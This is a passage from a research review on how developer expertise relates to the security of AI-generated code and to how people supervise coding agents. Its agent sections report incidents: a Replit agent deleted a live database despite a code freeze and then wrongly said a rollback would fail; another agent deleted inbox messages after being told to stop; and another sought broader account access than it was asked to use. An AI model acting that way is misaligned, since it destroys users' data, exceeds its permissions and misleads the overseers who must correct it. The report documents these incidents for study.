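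Security experience had no significant effect. People who reported some averaged 1.95, slightly below the 2.20 of people who reported none. However, the researchers counted people as experienced if they had a degree in security, had taken a single course, or had worked on it in their spare time. The result therefore shows that a little exposure to security did not help much on this task, but it is poor evidence about specialists.

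### Whether AI makes experience less important

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience. Their analysis does not test this. A simplified version of the model that would test it is:

**log-odds of passing a check = α + β × AI + γ × experience + δ × AI × experience**

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which separate effects add up. AI is 1 if a person has the tool and 0 otherwise. If zero on the experience scale means average, β is the effect of AI on a person of average experience. The effect of experience without AI is γ. The last term, called an interaction, lets the effect of experience differ for people with AI. A negative δ would mean that AI narrows the gap between experienced and inexperienced developers.

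The model that Jost and colleagues describe assumes that five more years of experience have the same effect on the log-odds with Gemini as without it, so it cannot show whether Gemini changes that effect. It is also misleading to contrast a significant effect of experience with a non-significant effect of Gemini. The raw difference between paid Gemini and no AI was 0.45 of a check, at least as large as the estimated benefit of five more years of programming, but the study measured the benefit of experience more precisely.

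In the published averages, people with and without security experience scored almost the same without AI, at 1.81 and 1.80. With paid Gemini, the 31 people with security experience averaged 2.00 and the 19 without it averaged 2.68. The gap therefore shifted by 0.69 of a check in favour of people without security experience. This estimate is rough because the groups are small. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published variances, runs from about 1.6 in their favour to about 0.25 the other way. Paid Gemini could have helped people without security experience much more than the others, or the pattern could be due to chance.

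Experience did not reliably predict security before AI tools either. Jost and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In a 2017 experiment by Acar and colleagues, the security of code written by 307 GitHub users varied with their years of experience. In a password-storage study by Naiakshina and colleagues, years of Java experience had no significant effect. AI tools are unlikely to make the relationship simpler, since they change several times a year.

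### Twice as much working code, none of it fully secure

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave harder security tasks to 44 professional developers with at least a year of Java experience, and told them that security would count. Each developer completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail account using OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant a program access without giving it their password.

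All participants completed the easier task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder task, the share of participants who produced working code rose from 45% without Copilot to 91% with it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Programming experience and previous use of the same programming interface also made working code more likely. Familiarity with the relevant security standards had no significant effect on whether the code worked.

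No solution was fully secure, regardless of the developer's background or whether they used Copilot. On the easier task, every program failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the server it was contacting, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have posed as that server. On the harder task, every program lacked several protections against hijacking of the permission process. The standard was strict, since one missing protection made a solution fail, but several of the missing protections are established good practice.

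Java's defaults seem to have mattered more than the developers' experience. Java automatically checks that a certificate comes from a trusted issuer, and all but three of the 44 developers left that check on. For this task, Java did not automatically check the server's name, and none of the developers added that check.

Everyone failed, so the pass mark cannot separate experts from beginners, and this study does not show that expertise is useless for security. It does show that AI can raise output without improving security. Of the 22 people who attempted the harder task without Copilot, 10 finished with a program that worked but was insecure, compared with 20 of 22 with Copilot. An employer who checked only whether the program ran would have seen a large improvement and missed the security flaws.

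Few of the developers asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their requests, but five had copied the wording from the task description. The two who raised it deliberately both rated their familiarity with security as high or very high. One asked for a review of finished code, received several recommendations and ended the task without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and still received code that accepted any certificate, even a forged one. Copilot corrected the mistake when the developer asked it to double-check the code. These cases suggest that security knowledge may prompt developers to ask about security, but two people are too few to establish this, and only one got safer code by asking.

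Most participants also failed to recognise the result as insecure. On the easier task, 3 of the 22 people without Copilot and 1 of the 22 with it disagreed that they had solved the task securely. On the harder task, 5 people without Copilot and 2 with it disagreed. Fewer people recognised the problem when they had Copilot, but the difference was not significant. People with less programming experience tended to judge their own code less accurately, but that trend was not significant either.

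Mousavi and colleagues then tested what a simple follow-up request could have achieved by reopening 38 of the Copilot conversations and asking Copilot to review the code and improve it in line with good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases where the code allowed outdated encryption, and the one case where the code accepted any certificate. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. On the harder task, it recommended protecting stored secrets but did not solve the problem, and it never mentioned several of the missing protections.

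This is a better result than Deng and colleagues got from a similar request in the experiment described earlier, where the old flaw came back almost as often as before. The flaws fixed here may have been easier, because choosing a current version of an encryption standard takes one line of code and requires no knowledge of the particular program. A beginner could have sent the same follow-up request as an expert and would have fixed the same simple mistakes. Finding the remaining mistakes would have required knowledge that neither Copilot nor most of the professionals applied.

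### What people do without a reminder

Mousavi and colleagues, Jost and colleagues, and Asare and colleagues all told participants that security mattered, but a freelancer's client often doesn't mention it. Naiakshina, Speckels and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, therefore varied whether people received security instructions as well as whether they had an AI assistant. They asked people to write the registration code for a website, which has to store passwords safely, under four conditions: no extra help, an AI assistant, security instructions, or both. They observed 21 computer science students in a laboratory and ran an online experiment with 80 freelance developers.

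Many participants relied on AI for the security part of the work and often put convenience first. Explicit security instructions could steer them towards safe storage, and the researchers conclude that AI tools are not sufficient without such guidance. Andročec got a similar result when he added a security paragraph to his requests in an experiment without human users. Studies that remind participants about security therefore probably make everyday AI-assisted work look safer than it is.

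In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how developers handle security when their tasks don't mention it. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then observed 14 of them working with Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose among adding a feature, starting a new project and repairing a faulty file upload. Although the task descriptions left out security, the interview had just covered it.

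None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first request to the agent, though some had described the relevant dangers minutes earlier. Two later found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One, with about two years of experience, noticed that the agent's code for editing a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. This closely resembles the invoice flaw. The other, with three years of experience, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent mentioned attacks that overload a website with traffic, which he had not considered.

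Bappy and colleagues grouped participants according to whether they entered the profession before AI coding tools were widely available, while the tools were spreading, or afterwards. They report that these groups did not reliably predict security performance. Their participant table shows that 1 of 6 people in the earliest group found a problem without being prompted, as did 1 of 4 in the middle group and none of 4 in the latest. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a large effect. No participant had more than five years of experience, and two people in the earliest group reported only two years, which does not fit that group's cut-off of 2022. The groups also do not separate programming experience from experience with AI tools.

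The researchers suggest that specific security knowledge and a habit of checking made the difference. This is plausible and fits the weak results for years of experience elsewhere, but the evidence here comes from only two people. The finding that all 14 participants left security out of their first request is more dependable. A larger survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), also finds a gap between knowing and acting. It compares non-developers, novice developers and professionals who vibe code. All three groups know that AI-generated code has limitations, but their ability to respond varies with experience, and non-developers more often leave all of the code to the AI. The survey relies on self-reports, so it doesn't measure how much safer the professionals' finished code is.

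### Newer models and coding agents

These experiments all used models far behind those of late 2026. Codex dates from the first years of AI coding, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also several generations old. By November 2026, Sun and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though without human users. The exact error rates are a poor guide to current tools, and a current model would probably avoid many of the weak ciphers that Codex suggested. Users' habit of leaving security out of their requests may change more slowly, because a better model does not make them more likely to specify who may see which records.

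Most of the experiments also tested assistants rather than agents. Bappy and colleagues used an agent but had no comparison group without AI. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents, running an automated scanner on each project before and after every commit to count new security warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for commits that people wrote alone.

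The low figure for joint work suggests that using an agent need not add many flaws if the user stays involved. But people choose when to vibe code, and they may do so in projects where they would have been careless anyway. The comparison is also between ways of working, so it does not show whether experienced users work more carefully. A randomised trial with current agents, with enough beginners and specialists in each group to estimate δ, would answer that question much better than any study in this table.

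| Study | Model or tool | Kind of expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Codex | Security class; years of programming | A security class was associated with about twice the odds of a secure answer; years of programming pointed the same way but were not significant |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex, smaller model | Main comparison was AI against no AI | Similar rate of severe flaws, but more code and so more flaws in total |
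| Asare and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Main comparison was AI against no AI | No significant difference in security |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | Years of programming; any security experience | Programming experience helped modestly; security experience had no significant effect |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | Programming experience; use of the same interface; familiarity with security standards | The first two made working code more likely; nobody's code was fully secure |
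| Naiakshina and colleagues | AI assistants | Students and freelancers, studied separately | Explicit security instructions steered people towards safe password storage |
| Bappy and colleagues | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | When the person entered the profession | No reliable link with security performance, in a very small sample |

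## Why users accept insecure code

To catch a flaw, a person has to suspect that something may be wrong, know what to look for, read or test the code for it, interpret the result correctly and repair the fault. Failure at any of these five steps leaves the flaw in the program. In the formula for expected harm, d (the share of flaws that someone catches before release) is therefore roughly the product of the success rates at the five steps. A hypothetical expert who succeeds 90% of the time at every step catches 0.9⁵, or 59%, of flaws. If she is in a hurry and suspects a problem only half the time, the share falls to 33%, although she knows as much as before. An automatic scanner can start at the third step without anyone suspecting a problem, which is a good reason to run one on code that looks fine.

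### One flawed form, step by step

Suppose the yoga teacher's booking site has a form where students edit their phone number and email address, and the AI-written code contains the mistake that one of Bappy and colleagues' participants caught. The server updates the record that matches `request.user_id`, which the browser sends with the new details and the visitor can change. It should use `session.user_id`, the identity the server recorded at login. A student who changes the ID in the request can replace someone else's email address with his own, ask for a new password and take over the account.

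The teacher tries the form on her own record and it works, so she has no reason to suspect a problem. This is normal for non-experts. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in every script that three AI platforms wrote in response to realistic non-expert requests, and concludes that the person deploying the scripts would have no reason to suspect any. Glas and colleagues describe how less experienced developers come to treat working code as good enough. Experienced developers know that such flaws exist but may not look for them. Several participants in Bappy and colleagues' study said they review code strictly when it is going to customers and more leniently when it is internal or experimental. One admitted to having become lazy with AI tools and no longer reading code line by line.

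Even if the teacher became suspicious, she would still have to know that a visitor can send the server a request that the form would never produce. Someone who has only ever filled in forms is unlikely to know this, and the programmer with fifteen years in game graphics might not know it either. A web developer knows it but may assume that the framework (the ready-made foundation of the site) already checks who is sending the request.

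It is difficult for a novice to find the mistake by reading the code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners struggle to understand code written by language models. This line has sensible names and tidy formatting, and its only flaw is where one value comes from. Testing is more reliable, but it takes two accounts and a tool for altering requests. An expert could run the test in a few minutes, but under a deadline she may put it off because all the tests of normal use pass.

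The altered request then comes back with the message "Profile updated". A novice could easily take this as good news, but it proves that the flaw is real. Experts are more likely to err by dismissing a true warning after seeing many false alarms from scanners. Still, developers have good reason not to accept every warning. In interviews reported in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 5 of 24 participants cited false alarms as a reason to leave the final judgement to a developer. One pointed out that an automatic fix for a false alarm can introduce the defect it was meant to remove.

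A proper repair takes the student's identity from the login session. Hiding the student's number from the form is tempting because the page looks safer and still works, but an attacker can put the number back into the request. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch like this a fake fix because it passes the tests that the developer can see but leaves the underlying flaw. After the proper repair, someone should check the invoice and booking pages for the same mistake, a step that an expert in a hurry may also skip.

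Biolo and colleagues expect AI help to produce more fake fixes, but their pilot study found fewer. Eight PhD students repaired flawed Python programs, some by hand and some with a small OpenAI model, and hidden tests then attacked the results. The students made two fake fixes in 16 submissions by hand and none in 16 with AI. The sample is far too small to show that AI helps, though it does show that people can produce fake fixes without it.

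### Why years of programming can teach little about security

A programmer who breaks the checkout button usually finds out within minutes, but may never notice a security flaw in the profile form. An attacker who exploits the flaw has good reason to keep quiet, and a student who loses her account may blame her own weak password.

This difference matters for how people acquire judgement. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes, for example among commanders of firefighting crews. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have valid cues, meaning signs that regularly go with particular outcomes, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. They also list good feedback among the features of professions where experience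 builds skill. In one of their examples, nurses could detect dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, because the babies showed early signs and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to recognise them.

Software security seems to meet the first condition reasonably well. For example, code that takes a user's identity from the request is a valid warning sign, visible to anyone who knows it. Most programmers fall short on the second. Suppose a programmer leaves 6 vulnerabilities a year in finished software, and someone discovers 5% of them and tells her. On average, she learns of 3 in ten years, and by then she may have forgotten why she wrote the code that way. Meanwhile, she finds out many times a day whether her programs run. These figures are invented, but the true imbalance is probably also very large.

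People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings that encourage false intuitions. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Similarly, someone who accepts AI code a hundred times without reading it, and gets a working page each time, has what feels like solid evidence that the habit is safe.

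Kahneman and Klein also argue that expertise is usually "fractionated", with professionals skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. If programming is similar, this may explain why years of experience predicted secure code weakly or not at all in the experiments described above. The account also suggests that security experience should help more when it includes practice with quick feedback. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, quickly learns whether an attack worked, while a developer who once took a security course gets no such practice. None of the experiments tested this prediction by comparing the two groups.

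A senior developer's sense that code "looks fine" is most reliable for the kinds of fault she has had feedback on. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so how sure she feels is weak evidence that she is right.

### Automation bias and complacency

People may accept insecure code because they lack knowledge, but also because working with an automated system makes them check less than they could. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) distinguishes two forms of this second problem. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures, and it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, such as pasting in the flawed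 profile code, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, such as releasing the form because an AI review listed no problems.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, expertise does not reliably protect against complacency or automation bias. They found complacency in both naive and expert participants, and practice alone did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Their review predates AI coding tools by more than a decade, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the same holds for developers.

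Some recent studies are consistent with the review. In a study by Bappy and colleagues, participants trusted the AI about as much for security-critical code as for routine code. Some described the AI as a junior colleague whose work they had to check, but they did not consistently ask it for secure code during the coding session. Bappy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often trusted insecure suggestions, including an outdated method of protecting passwords. Glas and colleagues cite interviews with developers who were more confident that they would catch the AI's mistakes than their performance justified.

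There is also evidence that developers do not accept everything these tools give them, but it is weaker than it first appears. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers eventually keep only 52% of AI suggestions. In a 2024 survey of 105 people who write software, reported in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025), 61% felt more cautious about releasing AI code than their own, and 44% said they spent more time reviewing its security. In the interviews about vulnerability warnings, 20 of the 24 participants wanted a developer to make the final decision. But developers can reject half of all suggestions for being clumsy or wrong and still miss the insecure ones, and the survey and interview results rely on what developers say about themselves.

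Neither body of evidence isolates automation bias, because a developer who misses a flaw in AI code might also have missed it in a colleague's code. To isolate it, researchers would have to give beginners and security specialists the same flawed code, telling half that an AI wrote it and half that a person did. None of the studies above did this. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, most people misjudged their insecure solutions with or without Copilot, which suggests that missing knowledge explains much of the problem.

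The remedy depends on why users accept insecure code. If the cause is a missing requirement, it can be written down. This probably explains why explicit instructions helped people store passwords safely in Naiakshina and colleagues' study, even though instructions did not prevent automation bias in the 2010 review. If people have the knowledge but do not use it, the tool may have to make them stop and think. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes "cognitive forcing functions", which make developers evaluate a suggestion and justify their decision before accepting it. The tool could also show several answers. Bappy and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model, and understood more, after seeing outputs that contradicted each other.

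### Learning a new library with and without AI

Using AI could also affect the skills needed to check code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and fetching records while handling missing ones. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

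The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without it, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant. In a pilot with 20 other people, those using AI also scored lower on the quiz, but they were significantly faster.

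The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since each error gave quick feedback about how Trio works. The quiz did not cover security, but someone who has never diagnosed a failure in a library will probably find it harder to test code that uses the library.

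The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. An experienced developer who leaves an unfamiliar library to the AI can miss out on the same practice.

The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

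| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the result | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
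| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average without AI. The people in the last row scored lowest and took longest. They constantly used the AI to check code, as many guides to safe AI coding recommend, but they had it solve the problems rather than explain them. This may still be a sensible way to remove errors from a single program, but it seems to be a poor way to learn to find them.

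People chose their own pattern, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and some of the groups are tiny. The table is therefore useful for ideas about good habits, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it shows cause and effect. The randomised comparison between the two groups is much stronger evidence, although it measured understanding right after the two short tasks, and a quiz a month later could have given a different result. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because even writing a question to a chat assistant takes some thought.

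### Do experienced developers lose skill?

A lower score on a new library shows that people learned less, not that they lost skills they already had. The nearest evidence on experienced developers comes from Kudriavtseva and colleagues' survey, which asked people to rate their proficiency at writing secure code with and without AI tools. In the most experienced group, with more than ten years, 70% rated themselves advanced without AI but only 10% did with it, and half rated themselves beginners when using AI. Among students, the share rating themselves advanced rose from zero without AI to 23% with it.

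Judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten veterans, so the drop from 70% to 10% would be a change from seven people to one. Across all 105 respondents, 24% rated their proficiency lower with AI, 20% rated it higher and the rest reported no change.

The survey also compared two ways of working at a single point in time, so it cannot show a decline. A veteran may have meant that the tool's code is less secure than her own, even if her skill has not declined. Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that experienced people are more aware of the flaws in AI code, while juniors overrate themselves. If so, the veterans' low ratings partly reflect good judgement.

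Some developers worry about losing skill. In the interviews about vulnerability warnings, six participants wanted to keep reviewing the findings themselves because they learned from doing so. The concern is reasonable, since people who stop reading code lose practice at it, but nobody has yet measured how much security skill experienced developers lose over months or years of AI use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, and they repeatedly find that AI raises immediate performance while later unassisted ability stays flat or falls, depending on how people use the tool. Data from everyday use covers far more people but records only what they produce with the tool. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

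### When AI explanations teach

AI tools can also supply some of the feedback that ordinary programming lacks. Glas and colleagues cite research in which many novices reported lasting improvements in their programming after using AI assistants, though these are self-reports about programming in general. For security, Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Secure Coding*, built a training platform for developers in industry. In each exercise, participants had to mark the flaws in a piece of vulnerable code on their own before they could ask a chatbot about what they had found. They revised their comments based on its answers and then repaired the code.

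Eighteen developers, most with more than ten years of experience, tried the platform at a workshop in March 2025. Half rated the chatbot's feedback as good or very good compared with a manual review. Amburi and colleagues conclude that AI can help developers find more defects when they use it as a second check, but that it can also foster overreliance. The exercise is weak evidence that people learned anything, because it followed two days of teaching on secure coding, only 14 people submitted a solution to any of the challenges, and no group worked without the chatbot.

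The order of the steps is still promising. Marking the flaws first gives people practice at suspecting a problem and knowing what to look for, which they leave to the AI when they ask it to "check this code". Researchers took a similar approach with the nurses. They interviewed them about particular cases, identified the signs the nurses had been using but couldn't name, and turned those signs into a training programme for new staff. Security specialists' warning signs are easier to write down, and an AI tool could point them out in the learner's own code within seconds of the mistake.

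Such feedback helps only if it is correct and the learner can see why. For the profile form, besides replacing `request.user_id` with `session.user_id`, a tool could set up two test students, show the teacher the altered request, and let her watch the second student's phone number change.

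## How novices and experienced users supervise coding agents

A coding agent that repairs the yoga teacher's profile form may also install packages, look at records in the site's database and restart the server. Any of these additional actions can do damage that doesn't show in the finished code, so many agents ask the user for approval before certain actions. The user therefore has to decide what the agent may do as well as review its code, and someone who reviews code well may still be careless about approvals, or the reverse.

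### What a permission prompt asks of the user

Suppose the teacher tells an agent to clear out old bookings, and the agent asks to run this command:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM bookings WHERE class_date < '2026-01-01'"`

A novice probably can't read the command, so she can only trust the agent or give up. A programmer sees at once that it deletes every booking from before 2026. But the command doesn't show whether `DATABASE_URL` points to a test copy or the live database, or whether a backup exists. Even an expert has to leave the prompt to check, and that step is easy to skip in a hurry.

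Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this is where users get the least information. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with a few reports involving both.

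Skilled users have such accidents too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several from the company's own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to restructure a production database, the live database a service depends on. Agents can also acquire more access than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automated check stopped it.

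The formula for expected harm covers flaws in finished programs, so it leaves these accidents out. A similar product describes them:

**Hₐ = A × p × (1 − c) × L**

Here A is the number of actions the agent attempts, p is the share that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous actions that someone or something stops, and L is the average loss from a dangerous action that isn't stopped. Reviewing the finished code does not increase c, because the agent has already acted by then.

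Developers who carefully review AI-written code don't necessarily review an agent's actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers who use coding agents described their habits. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

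Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who looked through diffs (displays of which lines changed) reported reviewing several risky types of action more closely. These are all self-reports, and approving a harmless action without close review can be sensible, so the survey doesn't show how many dangerous actions went ahead.

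### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the app builder Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told it always to show him proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Afterwards the agent wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. He recovered the data manually.

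Professional knowledge of AI risks doesn't ensure that an agent will follow a user's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions failed because they were only text in a conversation, and nothing in the system enforced them.

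Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. An experienced engineer might have insisted on separate databases before the agent did anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers' oversight often begins this early, when they configure the agent and plan the work.

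Lemkin later told Fortune that the deletion would still have happened if he had known more about AI tools, but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. By his account, experience with the tools would have sped up the recovery and so lowered L. His skill level is hard to judge because the article calls him both a software engineer and a tech entrepreneur. Most of the details come from his own posts.

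### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many similar requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% were bad, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The 39% doesn't measure caution either, because people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, users push back much more often when they can see what they are agreeing to.

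For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said that when a delivery is three hours away, he reads nothing, tests whether the result works and ships it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired or facing a deadline. They deliberately collected few background details in the survey, so they could not compare junior and senior respondents.

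Experienced engineers often want coding agents to ask fewer questions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 coding-agent users, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Wanting fewer questions is reasonable if the agent can recognise a risky step, but the agents in the incidents above failed to do so.

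People without a software background can supervise an agent fairly well when it asks them only a few clear questions. Yan asked 34 such people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases, and to approve or refuse each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and the prompts described them in ordinary language, such as "reading recent bank transactions". Participants blocked about 60% of these seven, or 68% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Participants had good reason to check each request, since more than a third deserved refusal, and 18 requests were too few to tire them much. Even so, 12 people let the agent read private messages that it did not need.

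### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more often. It measured experience by the number of sessions a person had run. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, in which the agent never stops to ask, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users, where a turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops. This rise suggests that fatigue is not the only influence on how people supervise agents, since fatigue alone would make them less attentive over time.

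Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise coding agents differently from new users. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also be better at judging when to intervene. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. On this reading, they have mostly stopped supervising individual actions, and their more frequent interruptions make up for little of that. The 90% figure is weak evidence by itself, though, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and most turns probably need no interruption.

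Part of the rise could simply come from the switch to automatic approval, because a person who no longer sees prompts has to interrupt in order to refuse anything. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Let *a* be the share of turns that people interrupt under automatic approval and *m* the share under manual approval, and suppose that neither changes with experience and that sessions contain equal numbers of turns. Then:

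0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%
0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

The solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. The switch alone would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted 21 times as often under automatic approval. The true gap is probably smaller, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for some other reason. They may have better judgement, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may just be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

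Users' reasons for interrupting are a better guide to what they are watching for. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have done that. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers named a misunderstood task as a reason to intervene, and 34% named a risky or destructive command.

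Better-aimed attention is therefore a plausible explanation when the goal is to complete the task properly. It is much less convincing as protection against dangerous actions, since a command can delete a table of bookings before anyone can stop it. The usage data can't settle the question because they don't show how many dangerous actions new and experienced users let through.

When these data were collected, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so beginners who left the settings alone got prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Beginners may now never learn to read approval prompts, a habit that earlier users gradually gave up.

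### Novices finish less often, which says nothing about security

The number of sessions a person has run doesn't measure how well they understand a given task. Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise, the source of the earlier accountant example, measured this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and judged how well the user seemed to know the task, choosing one of five levels with novice at the bottom and expert at the top. It based this rating on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The rating is therefore closest to domain expertise.

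Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, meaning that the session failed and produced no code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Occupation mattered less than expertise. People in software-related jobs had verified successes in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for others.

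The comparison holds constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the broad type of occupation. It doesn't fully separate expertise from success, because both are rated from the same transcript. A person whose session goes badly gets corrected more, which may make them look like a novice. The gap between novices and everyone else is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests.

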